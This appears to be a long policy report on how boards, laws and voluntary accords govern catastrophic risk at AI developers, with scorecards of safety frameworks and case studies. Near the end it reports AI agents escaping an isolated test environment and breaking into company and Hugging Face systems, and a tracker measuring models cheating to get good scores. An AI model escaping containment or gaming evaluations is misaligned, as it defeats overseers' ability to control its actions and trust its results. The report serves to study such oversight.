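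Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food regulations. The court replied that this did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). An AI developer's directors could get the same answer if they relied on the company's published safety framework and never asked for reports on how it was working. The duty is modest. The board must "try" to put a reasonable system in place, according to the court's opinion, quoted in Morris James' *Delaware Supreme Court Revives Fiduciary Duty Claims in Derivative Lawsuit*.

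Boeing's directors faced similar claims after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In September 2021 a Delaware judge let most of the case against them go ahead. She found that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no system for reporting on airplane safety and did not respond adequately to warnings, including press reports about the crashes, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021). She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, but a 2023 ruling about McDonald's confirmed that Delaware officers have oversight duties too. The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reported. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing rather than to the victims' families.

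The money went to Boeing because a Caremark claim belongs to the company, and shareholders bring it on the company's behalf. They must first show that the board cannot fairly decide whether to sue, usually because most of the directors would probably be liable themselves. They must also show bad faith, meaning that the directors were, in a phrase Goodwin (2019) quotes, "conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs". Carelessness is not enough, because most companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for it.

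Shareholders build these cases largely from the company's own records. Weil Gotshal (2021) therefore advised directors to document their oversight of safety as well as carry it out. Since 2025, Delaware law has mostly limited shareholders to formal records, such as minutes and board papers, so it matters even more if a danger never appears in them. Texas goes further by letting a listed company set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its stock, for shareholders who want to sue on its behalf. At SpaceX, a 3% stake would be worth tens of billions of dollars.

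Suppose two boards each oversee the invented cyber model, with its 1 in 100 yearly chance of a $50 billion attack. The first board never asks about cyberattacks. The second hears about the risk from its chief risk officer every quarter, questions the estimate, records the discussion and approves the release anyway. If the attack happens, shareholders have a plausible claim against the first board and almost none against the second. Delaware judges generally refuse to decide whether directors took too much business risk, which is why a Delaware court dismissed most of a case against Citigroup's directors over subprime mortgage losses in 2009. The hospitals can't bring a Caremark claim against either board, though they could try to sue the company under other laws.

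Delaware law does not extend this tolerance to illegal acts. Directors who knowingly let their company break the law breach their duty of loyalty, even if the company profits. If a statute requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, directors who knowingly approve a release that violates the framework could be personally liable. A court would still have to accept this argument for an AI company, but the possibility of personal liability gives state AI laws more force than their small fines alone would.

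### The duty to balance interests

Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI Group or Anthropic, have the same duty of oversight as directors of an ordinary corporation. They must also balance shareholders' interests against those of outsiders and the company's purpose. Delaware's statute does not set how much weight each interest gets. It protects informed directors who have no conflict of interest, unless they make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares counts as such a conflict only if it would in an ordinary corporation.

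An informed board could turn down the release of the cyber model because outsiders stand to lose more than the company gains, or approve it because the model also helps defenders. A court would probably uphold either decision.

Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company can sue over the balance. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic, $2 million was about a millionth of the company's value on its first day of trading, so thousands of funds and wealthy individuals may qualify. Few of them have a reason to bring a lawsuit that would lower the company's profits. A charity that received some of the stock the founders pledged might be an exception.

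The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose. Unless its charter requires more, it need not publish this report or have anyone else check it. OpenAI's stricter rule for safety decisions comes from the states' 2025 conditions, not this statute.

### The EU's code of practice

European law comes closer to regulating the amount of risk. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025.

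Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still applies to Meta, so the company must show regulators in some other way that it meets its legal duties.

A company that signs commits to the following steps for each systemic risk, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over a model.

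1. It defines criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. These are normally measurable tiers of capability, and at least one tier must be higher than anything the model has reached.
2. It justifies the criteria and explains how it will apply them to each risk and to the overall risk.
3. It compares the model with the criteria, leaving a safety margin for error in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected.
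4. It goes ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risks again.

The last step prohibits development as well as release. But the company chooses the criteria, and it may state them as capabilities without giving a probability of harm. It could accept the hypothetical cyber model with safeguards that stop 95% of attacks, without recording that this allows a severe attack once in 2,000 years. Officials who thought this too lax would have to argue that the company had failed to justify its criteria or to reduce the risk as the Act requires.

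The code also requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, managing them, challenging and monitoring the managers, and auditing the whole process. A board committee normally handles the oversight. This division of duties closely resembles the separation of risk owners, a chief risk officer and auditors that Campos and colleagues recommend. The board must also ensure that the people with these responsibilities have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. This is the most direct rule on enforcement spending in any of the instruments discussed here, though the company decides what amount is "appropriate".

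A company that signs must normally also bring in independent outside evaluators. It doesn't have to if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the Act. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The fines are for breaching the Act, not the code, but the Commission considers a company's commitments under the code when it sets the amount. A developer can avoid these duties for a particular model by keeping it off the European market.

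### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws for the largest developers. New York and Illinois largely followed California's model. The table draws on the California statute and on summaries in Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

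| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same, with more than $100 million in computing costs | The same as California |
| Revenue above which all duties apply | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
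| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and "internal governance practices". The statute sets no minimum standard for most of them. For example, a company must describe how it uses outside assessors, but it could apparently comply by stating that it seldom uses them.

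Some of SB 53's provisions are stricter than the companies' own frameworks. Developers must describe how they review their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, as well as before releasing it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A company may not make materially false or misleading statements about its risks or about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

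The law also gives directors information that management does not control. A large developer must provide a way for employees who work on critical safety risks to report dangers anonymously. At least once a quarter, it must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except for any officer or director accused in the report. Directors who had received a report would find it hard to claim that nobody had told them, and if they ignored it, the report could become evidence for the second kind of Caremark claim.

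The scope of these duties depends on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The harm must come from a single incident and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, but it covers hacking only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The hypothetical cyber model coaches a person through a hack, so the law would mostly not cover the worst danger it poses.

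SB 53 doesn't forbid competitor clauses, but a developer cannot use a rival's model to argue that a risk falls outside the law's definition. The definition excludes information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if they can find it outside other AI models, for example in a textbook.

A developer can still change its framework quickly, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. This fails the test of a separate and visible amendment procedure, because a developer could relax a threshold, release a model the next day that the old threshold would have blocked, and tell the public four weeks later.

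Only the attorney general, whose office sued OpenAI in November 2026, can seek penalties under SB 53. The hypothetical cyber model, at $300 million a year, would earn enough to cover the maximum fine for one violation in about 29 hours. Fines for several violations can add up, and a lawsuit also brings bad publicity and forces a company to hand over documents. Even so, a developer that cared only about money would not hold back a valuable model to avoid this penalty.

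The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Supporters of the ban could argue that it was the only provision aimed directly at the dangerous act. Opponents could reply that the word "unreasonable" was too vague for developers to know in advance whether a release was legal. A stated risk tolerance, which the bill lacked, would have answered that objection.

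Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, added a requirement that large developers hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company did what it promised, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as with financial audits, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Developers must also pay fees and assessments to the state, which cover at least some of the cost of supervising them.

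Another Californian bill, SB 813, proposed to reward developers for accepting outside checks. As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the state would license private organisations to certify AI systems, and developers could seek certification voluntarily. A certified developer would gain some protection against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. That protection could be worth far more than a $1 million fine, since one catastrophe can lead to billions of dollars in claims. But the licensed organisations would compete for customers, and developers would have reason to choose the least demanding one. If the standards were low, the people harmed would lose part of their claim and get little safety in return.

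Congress could override much of this. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary measures instead. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google welcomed the order.

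On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company promises four things:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that the models don't hack other systems;
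- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The committee is a bigger change for companies such as Alphabet than for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have safety committees. But the accord does not require the committee to set a risk tolerance or approve releases. If the auditor reports that the controls work as management designed them, the committee has met its obligations, even if the design accepts far too much risk.

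The accord is not legally binding. It sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" but also spoke of "tremendous self-policing". The accord also lets each company choose its auditor and sets no common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, considers the arrangement a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them, but the concern is reasonable.

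The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, at a meeting with officials on 3 December, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committee meet by that January date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards they are supposed to check. Still, anyone can now see whether a company has named an auditor by the end of the year, which was impossible with the original text.

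The government may yet add mandatory rules. Trump created a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal policy, and it has until about the start of February 2027 to make recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, wants to make sure the companies keep their commitments and is considering compulsory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is already investigating several AI companies. It has long treated broken privacy promises as deception, so it could try the same with a company that publicly promised an independent audit and never had one.

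### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Stated risk limit | No release above the limit | Board approval of releases | Adequate resources | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware oversight duty | No | No | No, but the board must try to monitor central risks | No explicit rule | No |
| Delaware public benefit duty | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, for companies that signed the code | Yes, though the company chooses it and may use capabilities | Yes | No, but the board normally oversees the risks | Yes, "appropriate" resources | Usually, and the Commission can test models |
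| California SB 53 | No, only capability thresholds | Only if the company's framework forbids it | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No, only capability thresholds | Only if the company's framework forbids it | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, only capability thresholds | Only if the company's framework forbids it | No | No | Yes, of compliance, from 2028 |
| White House Accord | No | No | No, but a committee receives reports | No | Yes, but not legally binding |

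In all three states, the rules a company must follow are mostly ones it wrote itself. Executives could once drop a promise silently, but breaking one now carries a legal penalty and changing one requires a public justification. This also gives companies a reason to remove firm promises, because a company that never promised to pause cannot be fined for failing to. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons, and the timing alone doesn't show that the law played a part, but any company in its position would have the same incentive.

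Legislators could counter this by prescribing some of the content. They could require a numerical tolerance for each kind of catastrophe, board approval before a model exceeds a set threshold, and publication of any change before the next release instead of within 30 days after the change. Officials would still not have to decide how much total risk is acceptable or divide it among developers, which are the judgements they have been most reluctant to make.

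## Scoring studies: how well the published rules meet risk management standards

State laws mostly hold developers to rules the developers wrote themselves, so the content of those rules matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, compares the text of twelve frameworks with risk management practice in older industries. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of outside experts graded companies on their conduct as well as their written rules.

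### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The twelve companies had promised at a 2024 international AI summit in Seoul to publish a framework, and did so. SaferAI's researchers turned the procedure of Campos and colleagues into 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them against a stated limit, treating them with safeguards, and governance. A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. It got 0% for not mentioning the subject, 50% for covering it moderately well with important gaps, and 100% only for exemplary coverage. Commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

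The overall score is a weighted average in which each group counts for a quarter.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
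| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

Anthropic's score of 34% means that its framework contained roughly a third of what the researchers were looking for, not that the company is a third of the way to being safe. The researchers deliberately set a standard that no AI company yet meets. To see what was feasible now, they combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which would score 54% overall, three times the median of 18%.

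The gap is widest in governance, where the imaginary framework scores 75% and the median is 20%. Most companies could apparently add a risk officer, a board committee and an audit to their written frameworks by copying other companies' provisions. The imaginary framework scores only 39% in risk analysis, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods.

Companies outside the five leading developers scored best on 16 of the 65 criteria. They may have better ideas, or they may find it easy to promise precautions for models they are unlikely to build soon. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

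### From a policy sentence to a percentage

One governance criterion is whether the board has a committee that oversees all decisions involving risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety and Security Committee can require reports from management, and the board "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". The raters gave OpenAI 90% for this. They gave Anthropic 25% because its policy named no risk committee, although its directors approved changes to the policy and received reports on models.

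The 90% counts for half of OpenAI's score on oversight. The rest depends on whether a governing body outside the board also oversees decisions, and there OpenAI got 0%, so its oversight score is 45%. Oversight makes up a fifth of governance, and governance makes up a quarter of the total. The committee therefore contributes

0.90 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.0225,

or 2.25 of OpenAI's 33 points.

OpenAI received the 0% despite being controlled by a nonprofit because the raters counted only what the framework itself describes, and OpenAI sets out its ownership in other documents. The 90% does not reflect whether the committee has enough staff to use its powers.

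### Risk tolerance, audits and tone from the top

The next table gives the results that bear most directly on boards, for the six main developers.

| Company | Risk tolerance | Board risk committee | Internal audit | External audit | Tone from the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 16% | 90% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 4% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
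| Meta | 22% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 13% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

No company stated its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. Meta did best because it described the outcomes it wants to prevent for each kind of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it didn't say what chance of such harm it would accept. Google declined to set acceptance criteria for models that pursue goals of their own because it considered its thresholds for them exploratory. None of the twelve companies explained how it would choose a limit, for example by consulting the public or a regulator.

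Seven of the twelve frameworks gave internal auditors no role. Microsoft scored highest because its framework is subject to the company's "independent internal audit", though it isn't clear whether the auditors would examine the risks or only check that staff had followed the procedure. Commitments to outside audits were more common, and G42 scored 90% for promising one every year.

"Tone from the top" is the attitude to risk that a company's leaders convey to everyone else. The raters could judge it only from the framework's wording. xAI got 50%, as much as Anthropic, partly for stating that it "seriously considers safety and security". Any company could write that sentence, and xAI scored 5% for its actual safeguards. Staff learn more about their leaders' attitude from what happens when a safety test delays a launch. This criterion makes up less than 1% of the total score, so it barely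 distorts the ranking.

### How the weights affect the ranking

SaferAI weights the four groups equally, which is reasonable, but so are many other weightings, and some would change the ranking. Anthropic leads OpenAI by about one point, and that lead comes entirely from governance. If governance counted for 15% of the total instead of 25%, and the other three groups shared the rest equally, OpenAI would be narrowly ahead. If governance were left out, G42 would drop from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google.

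A single added sentence could also have put OpenAI first. If it had mentioned an internal audit in the same terms as Microsoft, it would have gained 1.25 points, just enough to overtake Anthropic.

More seriously, a weighted average lets a company make up for a missing safeguard with something unrelated. SaferAI's researchers gave Anthropic's policy of May 2025 a score of 50% for its promise to pause. Anthropic replaced that policy in 2026. If the score for the promise then fell to zero, Anthropic's total would drop by about 1.6 points, putting it behind OpenAI. Anthropic could regain exactly the same amount by describing its board's safety and risk committee as fully as OpenAI describes its own. A committee is useful, but it's a poor substitute for a rule that stops a dangerous model. To treat safety requirements as non-negotiable, a scoring system would have to set a minimum for each one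 that high scores elsewhere couldn't offset.

### Promises that became weaker

xAI and Google revised their frameworks while the researchers were at work, so *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also tracks how the wording changed. In February 2025 xAI planned to have outside experts test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations. By August it said only that it "may" give outside testers certain unredacted documents and "may" notify the police. Google's earlier version named three internal councils that reviewed safety decisions, while the later one referred to an "appropriate governance function". Google also removed a numerical example, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, from its threshold for automated research. Both companies lost points.

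Neither gave a clear justification. The researchers contrast this with Anthropic, which dropped its promise to pause but published its reasons at length. A company may simplify its public document while making its internal rules stricter, but outsiders cannot tell this from a weakening of the rules unless the company explains the change.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its latest index, from July 2026, covers nine companies, including three from China and the French developer Mistral, but not Microsoft. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas up to 3 June, from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey. Seven experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The experts include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley,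 and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

The panel used no fixed weights, so each expert decided which indicators mattered most. Outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed, because the institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

| Company | Governance | Safety framework | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
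| Anthropic | B | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | F | Not graded |

Letter grades make some of the changes look larger than they are. OpenAI's average of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 for a C+, and xAI's 0.65 is just below the 0.7 for a D-. The institute also added indicators on serious incidents and military use, which may have lowered some grades even if the companies had changed nothing. The leaders have improved since the first index in 2024. That year Anthropic received a C, OpenAI and Google a D+ and xAI a D-, according to the United Nations University.

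Three of the four indicators in the governance grade concern whistleblowing, and the fourth is whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Risk officers, oversight and audits count toward the separate grade for safety frameworks. Anthropic's B for governance is therefore not evidence that its board has set a sound limit on risk.

The index's recommendations are more useful to a director than its letter grades. The index recommends that OpenAI stop its leadership from overriding the internal Safety Advisory Group. It remained unclear which internal body at Google could halt a deployment independently of the executives. xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

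Companies can contribute by answering the survey's 35 questions on subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai completed the survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The panel had to grade those four on public information, so their low marks may partly reflect secrecy rather than poor practice. The institute can't check the answers it received.

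### Where the studies agree and differ

Both studies rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and both criticise vague thresholds and the lack of independent checks. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence for the grade on safety frameworks, although the panel did its own grading.

The scorecards rank Google and Meta differently. SaferAI's researchers put Meta a point ahead, while the panel put Google well ahead, with an average of 2.01 against 1.32. A third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. The SaferAI team says Meta made more explicit commitments about modelling risks and monitoring models after release, whereas Google relied on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The other scorecards also count things outside the framework, such as safety research.

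The contrast is sharper on whistleblowing, where the frameworks alone gave a misleading picture of both xAI and Meta. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for the protections described in its framework, but the panel, which also considered how companies treat staff who raise concerns, gave it an F for governance. SaferAI gave Meta 0% because its framework contains nothing useful on the subject. The institute looked at Meta's separate whistleblowing policy and considered its quality reasonable, but said that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising the company.

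### What a score can show

A company's practices may be better or worse than its published rules. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual safety report, although it had committed to sharing test results. SaferAI's researchers still count it as a failing when a company leaves a good practice out of its framework, because the framework is supposed to let outsiders hold the company to account. This is fair, since California can't enforce a rule that exists only in an internal memo. But California's law also discourages firm promises, so a falling score might reflect legal caution rather than more dangerous behaviour.

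SaferAI's method also records whether a commitment exists without assessing its quality. A company could score well for having a threshold even if it were set so high that no model would reach it before doing serious damage. The company could also earn as much credit for using an auditor with no relevant expertise as for using a competent one.

Raters can reasonably disagree even about what a document contains. In its August 2025 framework, xAI set a limit of 1 answer per 20 restricted requests, yet the raters gave it 0% for numerical limits on its safeguards against misuse. They may have counted the figure under another criterion, or discounted it because xAI said only that it "may" use the limit. Another rater could reasonably have given 50%, though this would have raised xAI's total by less than half a point.

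The raters also choose what counts as good practice. Three of the six people who wrote SaferAI's study had helped write the risk management framework behind its criteria. A company that considered numerical risk estimates too unreliable to publish would lose points for a position that some experts share. The institute's indicators include whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A developer could disagree with that call and still run its safety tests well.

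Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that measures, among other things, how often models cheat to get a good score on a task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Neither result shows who at Google could have stopped a release. Gray Swan says it pays for these tests independently and controls the findings, but its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

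## Case reports: what companies did when safety limits were costly

Several cases since 2023 give some evidence of whether a company will follow its rules when that means losing money, staff or time, which scores for written frameworks can't show. In each case, it matters who decided, which written rule they relied on, what the company lost as a result, and whether anyone reversed the decision.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

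On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four of its six members made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no example. They used a board's ordinary power to replace a chief executive and cited no safety rule. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework a month later.

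Altman's dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many employees had also been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Altman returned, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

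The evidence is mixed on whether this was a safety decision that money overturned, as people often describe it. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, the firm found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Two months later, Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the two explanations overlap, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what they are told about it.

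The directors had full legal authority, but people without a vote reversed their decision within a week. The board could not point to a specific limit that Altman had broken, which weakened its position. Staff knew their chief executive and could not check the accusation against him when they had to choose a side.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

In February 2026, Anthropic came under pressure from a customer, the US Defense Department, with which it had a contract worth up to $200 million. The department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and Amodei publicly refused the day before the deadline.

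President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. The label threatened far more than the contract, because other defence contractors might also have to drop Claude. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

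Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered that case. The dispute did not end all of Anthropic's federal business. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* carried a headline about Anthropic expanding a government agreement "despite Pentagon blacklist".

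Anthropic kept the military limits despite heavy losses. They were easier to defend than most requirements in a safety framework because they prohibited two named uses. Two days before Amodei's refusal, Anthropic had replaced its policy and dropped its promise to pause. The limits restricted what one customer could do with Claude, whereas the promise could have stopped Anthropic's own development while its rivals continued. A company may find it easier to refuse even a very powerful customer than to fall behind a competitor.

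### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The company withheld the model from the public and gave access to selected companies and organisations, many of which maintain widely used software, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

Members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust reportedly encouraged the restriction. They can only advise on a release, so if the reports are accurate, they succeeded by persuasion. It isn't publicly known whether management would have done the same without them.

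Anthropic's safety framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it did not require the company to restrict the model's release. The decision to do so is evidence that a company may be more careful than its written rules require. But Anthropic's executives could have released the model widely without breaking the framework, and customers or investors might have persuaded executives at another company to do that. The cost of the restriction is hard to estimate. Anthropic gave up sales to ordinary users but kept some of the customers most willing to pay for computer security.

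### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed this mainly to an unreleased research model that was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and ran with reduced safeguards.

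OpenAI had already missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's technical report.

Based on later tests, OpenAI said that the protections it was using for customers at the time would have prevented the incident. Testers often turn such protections off to find out the most a model can do. That is a sound reason to remove refusals, but it makes monitoring and containment more important. OpenAI monitored the runs it considered most dangerous, but not some others in which models could use tools. When it replayed the agents' recorded activity through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert at a point in the recording about 30 minutes after the escape. According to Business Today, that was more than 30 hours before the agents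 broke into Hugging Face.

The Preparedness Framework did not clearly forbid any of this. It requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not yet classified any model as Critical. The company could therefore run a very capable hacking model with reduced safeguards and still comply with that part of the framework.

OpenAI had restricted an internal model before. Staff using a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the usual tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests. The company published this account the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The episode shows that OpenAI could stop using a model for safety reasons, which makes it harder to explain why warnings in a related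 area went unanswered.

### The first pause and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each type of work separately before allowing that work to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure.

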